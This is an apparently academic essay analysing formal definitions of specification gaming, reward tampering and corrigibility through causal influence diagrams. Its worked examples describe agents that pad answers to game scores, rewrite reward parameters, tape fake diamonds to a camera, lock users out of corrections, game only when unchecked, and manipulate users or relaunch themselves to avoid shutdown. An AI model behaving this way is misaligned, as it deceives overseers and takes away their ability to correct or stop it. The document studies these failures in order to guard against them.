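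Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If the agent can randomise freely, a non-constant proxy is unhackable with respect to a non-constant true reward only if both rank all policies identically. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so unless the two rewards rise in the same direction, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy. For example, working 90% of the time and gaming 10% scores 1.9 on the proxy, with an intended utility of 0.9, while working 94% of the time and idling 6% scores 1.88, with an intended utility of 0.94.

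Useful unhackable proxies exist if there are only finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable. It ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5). Even so, the robot gets the most points by cleaning all three rooms, which is also best for the owner.

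So a hackable proxy need not lead to any gaming. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call their definition "arguably too strict". They chose it because training does not reliably find an optimal policy and can suddenly move from one kind of behaviour to another. Only an unhackable proxy is guaranteed to be safe whatever path training takes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise objects that we cannot tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful.

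The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes proxy misspecification from reward hacking. A proxy is misspecified if it does not preserve the true preference order. Reward hacking occurs only when optimisation pushes the system towards outputs that score well on the proxy but are actually worse. To apply this definition, we still have to decide what "worse" is relative to.

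### Comparing the agent with ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the agent with a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. They do this for two reasons. First, if a designer mistakenly rewards the exact opposite of what they want, the result will be bad, but it seems odd to say that the agent hacked a proxy, since the reward was never a reasonable proxy. Second, a system with mediocre results has not necessarily hacked its reward.

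Their definition therefore requires the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

If the assistant can only work or game, this definition excludes the first model. The score Q + 2F is 1 for working and 2 for gaming, while the intended utility is 1 and 0 respectively. Their correlation is −1 under any base policy that includes both, so the score doesn't qualify as a proxy. This is reasonable, because a designer who had seen only these two kinds of answer would have no reason to choose that score.

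The definition gives the results we want when idling is a third option. Suppose the base policy works half the time and idles half the time. The score Q + 2F and the intended utility are then both 1 for working and 0 for idling, so they are perfectly correlated. The policy that maximizes this score always games, which lowers the intended utility from 0.5 to 0, so this is reward hacking. The score 2Q + F is also perfectly correlated with the intended utility, but maximizing it leads the assistant to work every time. This raises the intended utility to 1, so there is no hacking.

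If the base policy works 50% of the time, idles 40% and games 10%, the correlation for Q + 2F drops to about 0.47. The proxy looks good here because people rarely see the policy gaming it. As long as the base policy sometimes works, the correlation is positive exactly when the policy idles more often than it games.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in four realistic settings and a simple grid world. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. The two were correlated under a model of human driving. But the agent, which controlled some of the cars, learned to block the on-ramps, which let cars already on the motorway go faster while others waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to −57,400. In all five settings, the correlation between proxy and true reward broke down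 under optimisation.

If gaming takes the agent to situations that are rare under the base policy, as their explanation holds, then penalising it for going there should help. In the traffic simulator, the best version of this penalty gave a true reward of about −1,150, better than human driving. This supports the idea that the correlation fails in situations the base policy seldom reaches.

Whether a policy counts as hacking depends heavily on the choice of base policy, though. Suppose the base policy works only 10% of the time and idles otherwise, for an average intended utility of 0.1. If the assistant can write padded answers that happen to be right a fifth of the time, these score 2.2 on average under Q + 2F, so it will write only padded answers. Its intended utility is 0.2, which beats the base policy, so it isn't hacking by this definition, even though it could have been right every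 time. For the boat, human players are a natural base policy. Unlike the boat, they finish the race, so the boat counts as hacking provided that the players' scores correlate with their progress.

The definition also needs a true reward, which is often unavailable. In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy directly on the large model because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimisation.

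### Spurious features in reward models

Researchers most often describe gaming in causal terms when they discuss reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and a language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. The reward model may learn that people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, and the language model can then exploit this.

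In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw a diagram in which an answer has two kinds of features: causal features, such as the quality of a mathematical solution, which should affect the predicted reward, and non-causal features, such as length, which should not. Both kinds have arrows to the predicted reward, and they attribute reward hacking to the arrow from the non-causal features. They want the reward to be independent of these features, a condition they call causal invariance.

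Their method splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and predicts the reward from the first alone. A second predictor estimates people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make those estimates fail. This pushes preference information into the first part. On mathematical and dialogue tasks, the method improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them, and made the rewards less sensitive to length and flattery.

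The non-causal arrow corresponds to the arrow from F to the score in the assistant models. If we delete it, the scores become Q and 2Q, and both assistants work, so removing the arrow is a good remedy in this case. But the presence of the arrow does not define specification gaming, because the assistant that scores 2Q + F has the arrow and works anyway.

An assistant can also game a score that contains no spurious features. Suppose the designer also values detailed answers, so length is part of the task and the intended utility is 2Q + F, but the score is still Q + 2F. Both features now belong in the reward, so the score satisfies causal invariance. The assistant still pads its answers because the score gives the features the wrong weights. Padding yields an intended utility of 1, while working would have yielded 2.

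A further difficulty is that the method of Yang and colleagues judges which features are "non-causal" by human preferences. It trains on those preferences, so it can remove a feature that the reward model has wrongly associated with them. But if people really do reward flattery, flattery will help to predict their choices, and the method is unlikely to remove it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) places the problem in the human preference label itself, with an arrow to it from spurious factors such as length. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a person who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. The feedback then differs from what the person wants, and a perfect model of the feedback would reproduce the error.

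These diagrams also differ in the direction of their arrows. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws a path from the response to its surface features and on to the estimated preference, the same shape as the path for an ICI. But the diagram has no path from the response to the person's true preference, so in it no answer could satisfy the person better than any other. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) instead treats the spurious feature as a confounder, a common cause of the system's reasoning and its score. A common cause comes before the decision, so the system could not have an ICI on it. For a language model that chooses the length of its answer, the first direction is right, but the diagram also needs a path through the quality of the answer.

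### Combining the misfit and the route

The best definition available combines the comparison made by Laidlaw and colleagues with a modified ICI. It needs a model with both a score and an intended utility, as well as a base policy. A policy games the score if:

- the score correlates positively with the intended utility under the base policy;
- the policy is optimal for the score;
- the policy yields less intended utility than the base policy.

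These conditions establish that the score doesn't match what the designer wanted. To find which variable the agent games the score through, we compare the agent's decision with the lower-scoring decision that would have been best for the designer. The agent games the score *through* X if giving X the value it would have had under that better decision would lower the score. This is the ICI comparison with the alternative decision specified and "≠" replaced by "<".

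If the first model allows idling and the base policy works half the time and idles the other half, the assistant games the score through length. Shortening the answer would lower the score from 2 to 0, while correcting it would raise the score to 3. The assistant that scores 2Q + F and the one that writes correct but long answers are not gaming, because both give the designer more than the base policy does. The delivery robot games its score through its location if the base policy is a courier who either reaches the customer or never leaves the depot. This is true but not very informative, since the robot would also use its location to do the job properly.

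An agent can game a specification through several variables at once. Suppose an assistant earns a 2-point bonus if its answer is long or flattering, and it writes answers that are both. Removing either feature alone leaves the bonus in place, so there is no ICI on length or on flattery, even though the assistant is plainly gaming. The test has to change both features together, which Carey's extension of the ICI to sets of variables allows.

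An ICI also requires that the influence matter under every optimal policy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if even one optimal policy does worse than the base policy. The two criteria can therefore disagree when several policies are optimal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues describe a recommender that earns 1 whenever the user watches, and the user will watch either content they like or addictive content. Always showing the first and always showing the second are both optimal, so the score allows gaming but doesn't favour it. The combined definition tests one policy at a time, so it can distinguish this case from one where the score favours gaming.

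The ICI is most useful before the system is built, because a missing path rules out a way to gain reward, whatever the designer wants. MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues propose, removes the ICI on later states and rewards. Each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, and the agent does not optimise for rewards that come after its next step. A coding agent therefore gains nothing from writing easy tests just so that its later code will pass them. It still has an ICI on the overseer's approval, though, so it may flatter the overseer or mislead them about what an action will achieve.

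A path that remains in the diagram is harder to interpret. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider giving the human evaluator an AI helper that points out errors and attempts at manipulation. The helper may make the evaluator much harder to fool, but the system's behaviour still affects the evaluator's preferences, which still affect the feedback. The diagram therefore admits the same ICI on those preferences however well the helper works.

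Someone has to supply information about the intended utility to determine whether the system is actually gaming. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collect it by asking people whether they prefer the behaviour of an agent optimised for the proxy or that of a reference policy. They use the answers to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. The designer does not have to write down the true reward in advance, but the method relies on people who can recognise the worse behaviour.

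## Does a control incentive on the reward process define reward tampering?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system would try to manipulate its objective function, or the people who oversee it, to obtain reward. *Agent Incentives* interprets this as an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the objective function or on the overseer's behaviour. The incentive explains why an agent can benefit from tampering, but it does not define tampering. An agent that protects its reward function from a vandal can have the same incentive, and the incentive appears in a diagram only if the modeller has already marked part of the world as the reward function.

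### A reward function inside the environment

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). The environment's current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is, and a fixed function gives the reward for each state. The agent cannot change this function because it is not part of the environment. In practice, though, the program that computes the reward is part of the world, and the agent may be able to alter it.

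Everitt and colleagues therefore put the reward function inside the environment. They divide the state at time t into S_t, which covers features such as the positions of objects, and Θ_t, the implemented reward parameters. Together these determine the reward, R(S_t; Θ_t). A separate node, Θ*, represents the intended parameters, which describe what the user wants. The first implemented parameters depend on the intended ones but may not match them. Later ones depend on the previous implemented parameters, the intended parameters (since the user may make corrections) and the agent's actions.

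The agent's first action, A1, can now affect the next reward by two routes:

A1 → S2 → R2 and A1 → Θ2 → R2.

The user wants the agent to take the first route. The second runs through the reward function, and an agent tampers with that function if it inappropriately influences the implemented parameters. According to the paper's first version, from 2019, an agent normally changes reality to match its objective, while a tampering agent changes the objective to match reality.

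Everitt and colleagues conclude from the second route that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have tampering as an instrumental goal. An exception is an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, since the agent gains nothing by changing that function.

The 2019 version also defined a "tampering incentive" as any incentive for control that the agent can act on. By that definition, an agent whose user wants it to move a box has a tampering incentive on the box's position. The revised version avoids this by using "tampering" only for inappropriate influence, but that requires a definition of "inappropriate".

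### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, as in the puzzle game Sokoban. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but no rocks. The intended reward at each step is therefore the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area),

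where each parameter is +1 or −1. The parameters are tiles in the grid, and the agent can change them by walking onto them.

The layout differs between publications. The 2019 version starts with one diamond, three rocks and the correct parameters. The main level of the released code, in DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, has the same contents and a four-cell goal area. The revised paper has one diamond and two rocks. Its reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake, and a user can correct it.

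Suppose that in the revised layout the starting parameters are the reverse of the intended ones, and the goal area has room for all three objects. The agent can keep the wrong reward function, accept the user's correction, or set both parameters to +1. The table gives the reward per time step.

| Course | Parameters (diamond, rock) | Observed reward for delivering everything | Delivery that earns most | Observed reward for that delivery | Intended reward for that delivery |
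|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wrong function | −1, +1 | 1 | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Accept the correction | +1, −1 | −1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to +1 | +1, +1 | 3 | all three objects | 3 | −1 |

If the agent delivers everything, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1 whichever course it takes, but the observed reward ranges from −1 to 3. Changing the parameters changes the observed reward without changing anything the user cares about. An agent that also chooses what to deliver can earn 2, 1 or 3 per step, so a standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and delivers everything. It can also deliver the rocks first and keep earning 2 per step while it goes to change the diamond parameter.

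To check for an ICI, we can treat the agent's whole policy as one decision. Suppose the agent delivers everything, but the parameters take the values they would have had if it had left them alone. The reward falls from 3 to −1 + 2 = 1, so there is an ICI on the parameters. There is also an ICI on the positions of the objects, because the reward would be 0 if they had all stayed outside the goal area.

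In the released layout, an agent that leaves the correct parameters alone can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering the diamond. If it sets the rock parameter to +1 and delivers everything, it earns 4, while the intended reward falls to 1 − 3 = −2. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in another variant, where the agent can push a word that determines which objects earn reward. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper.

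### Fake diamonds

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and give it false information. To model this, Everitt and colleagues add an observation, O_t, which is all that the reward function sees of the state. New parameters, Θ^O_t, describe how the observation depends on the features of the state that matter for the task. An agent tampers with the input if it changes this relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". The route to reward is

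A1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2,

so they again conclude that a standard agent may have this kind of tampering as an instrumental goal.

In their example, the agent and the reward function share a view of four tiles next to the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The best strategy is to add four fake diamonds and then go look at the goal area. This earns 4 if the goal area fills the view, although the agent has delivered nothing. Delivering the grid's only real diamond would earn 1. There is an ICI on the observation parameters because the same visit without the fake diamonds would earn 0.

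The pictures also block the agent's own view, so it has a reason to leave the lens clear if it still needs to find its way around. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the reward function has a separate camera, which strengthens the overall incentive to tamper.

### Deciding what counts as the reward function

The ICI on the parameters depends on drawing them as a separate node. If we merge S_t and Θ_t back into a single state, the grid becomes an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function, which gives 3 points to the state where both parameters are +1 and all three objects are in the goal area. The agent behaves as before, but now it is simply reaching the state with the highest reward. The diagram has one route, from action to state to reward, with an ICI on the state. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary MDP cannot show whether an agent is tampering.

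The definition needs someone to decide which part of the world is the reward function. Suppose tape on the floor marks the goal area, and the agent can move the tape around a diamond instead of pushing the diamond into the goal area. This is tampering if the tape is part of the reward function but an efficient solution if it is part of the ordinary state, even though the grid and the rewards are the same in both cases.

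The same problem arises in software. The coding model that rewrote its test function was tampering if the test determined its reward. But when a programmer asks a model to update an outdated test, the test file is part of the task.

The choice isn't arbitrary, because designers usually know which program computes the reward and can mark its code and memory as a node before they know what the agent will do. Choosing the node is harder when the reward depends on human judgement. The evaluator's opinion of an answer is part of the reward process, but it is less clear whether the evaluator's general knowledge, which a good answer might improve, is also part of it.

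### What makes influence inappropriate

Marking the reward function is not enough to define reward tampering, because some changes to it are welcome. The 2019 version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues distinguishes tampering from user corrections and accidents by the source of the change. The graph does not show this distinction, because the implemented parameters have arrows from both the intended parameters and the agent's action, whoever makes a particular change.

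We can't avoid the question of source by counting a change as tampering only when it makes the reward function worse, because the tampering in the paper's own rocks-and-diamonds example makes the function better. The agent changes the diamond parameter from −1 to +1, which is the value the user intended. The change leaves one parameter wrong instead of two. The intended reward also rises from −2, for delivering the two rocks, to −1, for delivering everything.

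The source criterion classifies this case correctly, since the agent made the change without permission. However, it also covers an agent that notices the mistake and sets both parameters to their intended values without asking. Some users would be grateful, while others would never want an agent to edit its reward function. Who is right depends on how much authority the agent should have, which is not a causal question.

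The source can also be hard to identify. If an agent misleads its user into changing the parameters, the user makes the change, but the agent caused it. Everitt and colleagues treat such deceit as a form of reward tampering. A definition based on the source therefore needs an account of which influences on the user are legitimate. An honest report of an error in the reward function and a false one may lead the user to edit the same line of code.

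For inputs, the intended range of variation, rather than the source of the change, separates tampering from acceptable influence. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the reward function's input changes whenever the agent turns its head. This is normally acceptable, so someone has to specify which changes are not. The specification also has to relate the observation to the right features of the state. A camera with a picture taped over its lens still records whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state has not changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore define the parameters by the relationship between the observation and the task-relevant features, such as whether a diamond is present. The picture does change that relationship, but the designer has to say which features are relevant.

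### The same path for sabotage and repair

An agent can have an ICI on its reward function and still do what the user would want. Suppose the parameter tiles are in a side room that the agent can't enter, but the agent controls the door. Someone waiting outside will change the parameters if the agent opens it. Here are three versions of this example.

| Starting parameters (diamond, rock) | Who is outside, and the parameters they would set | Best policy | Reward | Reward for the same delivery with the other parameters |
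|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | the user (+1, −1) | keep the door shut, deliver both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| +1, −1 | a vandal (−1, −1) | keep the door shut, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | the user (+1, −1) | open the door, deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |

In the first version, the agent prevents a correction because it would earn only 1 if it let the user in. In the second, it protects a correct reward function from sabotage. In the third, it earns nothing under the faulty function, so it lets the user repair the function. The path from the action through the parameters to the reward is the same in all three versions, and the last two columns show an ICI on the parameters in each.

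Counting only influence that raises the score helped with specification gaming, but it does not help here, because the agent's influence on the parameters raises its reward in all three versions. We also can't define tampering as changing the parameters, because the agent does harm in the first version by keeping them as they are and does good in the third by having them changed.

Everitt and colleagues want agents to resist changes caused by accidents and adversaries while accepting corrections from the user. They note that an agent can do both only if it can recognise which changes come from the user. A definition of tampering also needs to distinguish the user's changes from others.

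### Incentives and acts

Tampering is something an agent does, whereas an ICI is a fact about the best policies available to it. Everitt and colleagues say that incentives indicate how an agent would behave in the limit of increasing capability. An actual agent's behavior also depends on its training algorithm, its training data and even the random seed. If a robot never discovers the tiles that set its reward, it has not tampered with them, even if every optimal policy would. Similarly, in the experiment where language models rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1% of cases, they could presumably have gained reward by doing so in many of the others.

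An agent can also change its reward function without an incentive to do so. In DeepMind's code, a parameter flips whenever the agent steps on its tile. Suppose all the rocks are stuck against walls where the agent cannot move them, and the shortest route to the diamond crosses the rock tile. The agent flips the rock parameter, but this does not affect its reward because it cannot deliver any rocks, so there is no ICI on the parameter. We would probably call this an accident, although the reward function is now wrong and would reward the agent for delivering rocks if someone later freed them.

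A better definition would combine the act, the incentive and the designer's stipulations. The designer lists the components of the reward process, the permissible changes to each, and who may make them. An agent tampers with a component if it changes the component in a way the list does not allow, or prevents a change the list does allow, and thereby earns more reward than it would have without interfering. This definition covers the agent that sets both parameters to +1, the one that tapes fake diamonds to its lens and the one that locks out the user. It excludes keeping out the vandal, letting in the user and stepping on the tile by accident. The reward condition adapts the comparison behind the ICI and separates tampering from accidents, but most of the classifications depend on the designer's list.

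### Tampering and gaming

Researchers also disagree about how tampering relates to specification gaming. In their blog post, Everitt and colleagues use "reward hacking" as the general term for both. Anthropic instead treats reward tampering as a form of specification gaming, and compares it to hacking into an employer's payroll system to add a zero to one's salary.

In their revised paper, Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming but count input tampering as gaming too. The categories can overlap because "tampering" covers the whole reward process, while "gaming" concerns only the reward function. When the agent tapes fake diamonds to its lens, it is tampering because it interferes with the reward process. It is also exploiting a mistake in the reward function, which is unchanged but wrongly gives a high reward for the faked view.

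The difference matters because it affects which remedies can work. In principle, a better reward function can prevent input tampering. Everitt and colleagues prove this for reward functions that can take into account everything the agent has done and observed. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function can give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the grid with the fake diamonds, it would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right, and then stopping. They admit that such a function would have little practical use, since programming the policy directly would usually be easier. But it shows that the agent can get reward from fake diamonds only because the original function counts them as real.

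The same remedy does not generally work if the agent can replace the reward function. The original function might penalise tampering heavily, but it can no longer impose the penalty once it has been replaced. Tampering with the function is therefore not just a result of writing the wrong function, which is a good reason to keep it separate from gaming.

Gaming can also occur without tampering. If the parameters in the rocks-and-diamonds grid start out wrong and the agent cannot change them, it delivers the two rocks and earns 2, but the intended reward is −2. This is lower than the intended reward of −1 that results from tampering.

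### What a missing path guarantees

Everitt and colleagues could reply that they meant only that an agent has no instrumental goal to tamper when the path is absent, not that the path defines tampering. Each tampering problem they consider corresponds to a path in a diagram, and each solution changes the diagram to remove that path.

This reply answers several of the objections. If no path runs from the agent's actions through the implemented parameters to its reward, the agent gains nothing by controlling those parameters, so nobody has to decide whether its influence would be appropriate. A path without an incentive causes, at worst, an occasional false alarm.

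But the guarantee depends on the modeller identifying the reward function and drawing the right arrows. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward parameters have no direct effect on the rest of the world. This would be false if other agents could read the parameters and use them to decide whether to make a deal. An agent might then change its reward function to get a better deal, even if its own reward depended only on the state of the world.

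The reliability of a missing arrow also depends on how the designer removed it. Isolating or encrypting the reward program is meant to remove the arrow from the agent's actions to the parameters. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They prefer to change what the agent maximises so that later versions of the parameters no longer affect its objective. The arrow from those parameters to the objective is then missing even if the agent breaks the encryption.

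Even with the right diagram, the guarantee covers only influence that serves the agent's objective, so an agent may still step on a parameter tile on its way to something else. An agent with no path to its objective through the reward function won't obstruct a correction to preserve that function, but it also has one less reason to repair a broken channel through which the user sends corrections. Everitt and colleagues call an agent weakly corrigible if it merely tolerates correction. Strong corrigibility also requires an incentive to maintain the user's ability to correct the agent, so some control incentives on the reward process are desirable in a strongly corrigible agent.

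## What can response incentives say about gaming and tampering?

A variable has a response incentive (RI) if every optimal policy responds to it. RIs cannot define specification gaming or reward tampering, because the score and anything else that the decision affects can never have one. Variables that come before the decision, such as an instruction or the presence of an evaluator, can have an RI, which may be a symptom of gaming or part of a safeguard.

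### Why the score cannot have one

A variable can have a response incentive (RI) only if a directed path runs from it to the decision. The score is downstream of the decision, so a path back would create a loop, which the diagram does not allow. *Agent Incentives* also rules out an RI on the score because it defines RIs only for ordinary variables and gives utility nodes no outgoing arrows. In a single-decision diagram, reward parameters that the agent has changed and camera views that it has faked cannot have RIs either, because they are also downstream of the decision.

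Variables that the agent's decision does not affect often determine whether gaming or tampering will increase the agent's reward. Examples include the user's instruction, the reward function's starting parameters, and whether the evaluator is watching.

### Behaving well only when watched

Suppose an assistant can again work or game. Working earns 1 point. Gaming earns 2 points if nobody checks the answer and 0 if somebody does. The best policy depends on how often people check and on whether the assistant can see them doing it.

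| Checks | Optimal policy | Average score | RI on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, half the time | game only when unchecked | 1.5 | yes |
| Hidden, a quarter of the time | always game | 1.5 | no |
| Hidden, three quarters of the time | always work | 1 | no |

With visible checks, always working and always gaming both average 1, but the assistant does better by working when somebody is checking and gaming otherwise. If we add a check where there would have been none, the assistant works instead of gaming. Every optimal policy does this, so there is a response incentive on checking.

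With hidden checks, no arrow runs from checking to the decision, so no policy can respond to checking. If people check a quarter of the time, gaming averages 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, which is more than working scores. This assistant therefore games every time, even though it has no response incentive on checking. The assistant that sees the checks games only half the time. A response incentive on checking is therefore not necessary for gaming. Value of information doesn't identify gaming either, because seeing the checks would add 0.25 to the average score in both hidden cases, although one assistant always games and the other always works.

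An RI is also not sufficient for gaming. The recommender that earns clicks only for matching topics has an RI on the user's interest, which is what its designers want. Even an RI on checking can be harmless. Suppose gaming never increases the assistant's reward, but a checker awards an extra half point for an answer with its workings attached, and attaching them reduces the reward by 0.1. The assistant attaches them when somebody is checking, for a reward of 1.4, and leaves them out when nobody is, to avoid losing the 0.1. It responds to the checks but gives a correct answer every time.

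To tell the harmless response from the harmful one, we have to compare what the designer gets with and without a check. In the first example, the answers are correct only when somebody checks, which is good evidence of gaming. But the comparison doesn't detect the assistant that always games, because its answers are equally bad with or without a check. Carey similarly concludes that, for incentives in general, safety may depend on precisely how one variable responds to another, not just on whether it responds.

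An RI on the reward parameters is also neither necessary nor sufficient for tampering. In the earlier example, an agent controls the door to the room containing its reward parameters. If it can see the parameters and the user is waiting outside to correct them, it keeps the door shut when they reward rocks and lets the user in when they penalise both rocks and diamonds. There is an RI on the starting parameters if both cases can occur. If the parameters always reward rocks, however, keeping the door shut regardless of the parameters is an optimal policy, so there is no RI even though the agent locks the user out every time. An agent that can't affect its parameters may still have an RI on them, because it delivers rocks or diamonds depending on which earn reward.

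### Responding is not obeying

Designers sometimes want a system to have a response incentive. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a shutdown button, which a safe system should have an incentive to respond to. But a system can respond to an instruction by doing the wrong thing.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, illustrate this with a chatbot that first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user then either asks it to shut down (H = 0) or lets it continue (H = 1), and the chatbot decides whether to shut down (S = 0) or keep talking (S = 1). The user is equally likely to like or dislike the conversation. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who likes it and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0. Without manipulation, users ask for shutdown exactly when they dislike the conversation. Manipulation reverses their requests.

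Carey and Everitt discuss the first two policies in this table, and the others follow from the same model. "Vigilant" means, roughly, that the user asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.

| Policy | Responds to the request | Obedient | User vigilant | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, obey | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | yes | no | yes | 0.5 |
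| Manipulate, obey | yes | yes | no | −0.5 |
| Always shut down | no | yes | yes | 0 |

The first two policies both shut the chatbot down exactly when the user dislikes the conversation. No policy does better for the user, so both would be optimal even if the chatbot's objective were the user's utility. The chatbot's second decision would then have an RI on the request, since both policies respond to the request, even though one of them always disobeys it.

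Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

which means that if we set the request to "shut down", the system shuts down with certainty. An RI requires much less, since the decision need not change every time and the change can be in either direction.

Obedience also depends on whether the system actually shuts down, not only on what it decides. A chatbot that closes the conversation after starting another program to continue it has responded but not obeyed. The chatbot that always shuts down obeys without responding, and so does a robot that stops when its user pulls the plug, regardless of what it had decided.

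Manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of what they ask gives good results only if the chatbot is right about how manipulation changes the request. If a type of user is immune to manipulation, doing the opposite of what they ask gives an average utility of −0.5, while obeying them would give 0.5. Carey and Everitt describe a similar case with three options, in which an agent that misjudges the effect of its manipulation averages −2/3, while leaving the user alone and obeying averages 2/3.

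### Vigilance and caution

Obedience is not enough either, because the chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them shuts down on those who like the conversation and keeps talking to those who don't. Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition on the user. A vigilant user requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, shutting the agent down has higher expected utility than letting it proceed. They may also request shutdown in other cases.

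This calculation uses the agent's actual policy, including what it will do after the request, so the user counts as vigilant even when the chatbot manipulates them and does the opposite of what they ask. A user who dislikes the conversation fails to ask for shutdown, but the chatbot was going to shut down anyway.

An obedient agent can still harm a vigilant user by making itself indispensable. Suppose a system takes over a power grid and runs it badly, leaving the user with a utility of −2, but switching it off would cause a blackout and leave the user with −10. A vigilant user doesn't need to request shutdown, and is worse off than if the system had never started. Carey and Everitt call a policy cautious if shutting the agent down would leave the user with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level. Taking over the grid is not cautious, because shutdown would then leave the user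 below 0.

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the user's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever shutdown would be better than continuing, a vigilant user requests it and an obedient agent shuts down. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The user therefore does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would give an expected utility of at least 0.

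The guarantee also holds under some changes in what the user wants. Suppose the user stops caring about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey, with a utility of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The chatbot that does the opposite now gives −1 every time, whereas shutting it down would have given 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient for doing at least as well as shutdown under every change in the user's values and requests that preserves vigilance.

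### Influencing the instruction

The request comes after the chatbot's first decision and before its second. With two decisions, a variable can therefore have an instrumental control incentive (ICI) at the first and a response incentive (RI) at the second.

Suppose the chatbot's reward is now 1 if the conversation continues, 0 if it shuts down, and −10 if it continues after a request to stop. Half of users want to stop. All of them say so if the chatbot leaves them alone, but only a fifth do if it manipulates them. If the chatbot leaves users alone and obeys, it gets 0.5 on average. If it manipulates them and obeys, it gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, which is the best it can do. It then obeys every request, but 40% of its conversations continue against the user's wishes. If it manipulated users but their requests stayed as they would have been without manipulation, it would get only 0.5, so its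 first decision has an ICI on the request.

If the manipulation always worked, nobody would ask the chatbot to stop. The chatbot could then ignore requests without doing any worse, so the RI on the request would disappear. Both a policy of ignoring requests and an obedient policy would meet a weaker condition that Carey and Everitt call obedience "on distribution", which covers only requests that actually occur. The full definition requires obedience when the request is set by intervention, so it excludes the policy of ignoring requests.

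A later response can even be the reason for earlier interference. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that evaluates future states by its current reward function, while taking into account that its later actions will follow whatever function is then in place. The path that matters is

A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3,

where A1 and A2 are the agent's first two actions, Θ2 is the reward function after a possible correction, S3 is the resulting state, and R3 is the reward that the original function gives that state. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a correction would make the agent's later actions favour diamonds, which its current function penalises. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks. If A2 did not respond to the correction, A1 would have no reason to prevent it.

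Another design treats the correction as evidence about the intended reward function, which the agent tries to maximise. In the grid, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. Under suitable assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make that feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent might forcefully interrogate the user. It may also ignore a valid correction if it wrongly models how the user's feedback relates to their preferences.

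Removing the ICI on the request does not necessarily make the user vigilant. The utility indifference method compensates the agent for the reward it would lose if the user asked it to shut down, so it gains nothing by influencing the request. In a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, the agent manipulates the user anyway, because this raises its ordinary reward when no request comes. The agent still obeys requests to shut down, but some users who want it to shut down no longer ask. The average utility across all users is −1/4, which is worse than shutdown would give. The agent influences the request only as a side effect, so an ICI does not detect this influence, and the agent's response to the request does not prevent it.

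Vigilance excludes this manipulation, but only because its definition includes the user's true utility. Caution also depends on that utility, which a designer usually doesn't know. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew it could simply build an agent to maximise it.

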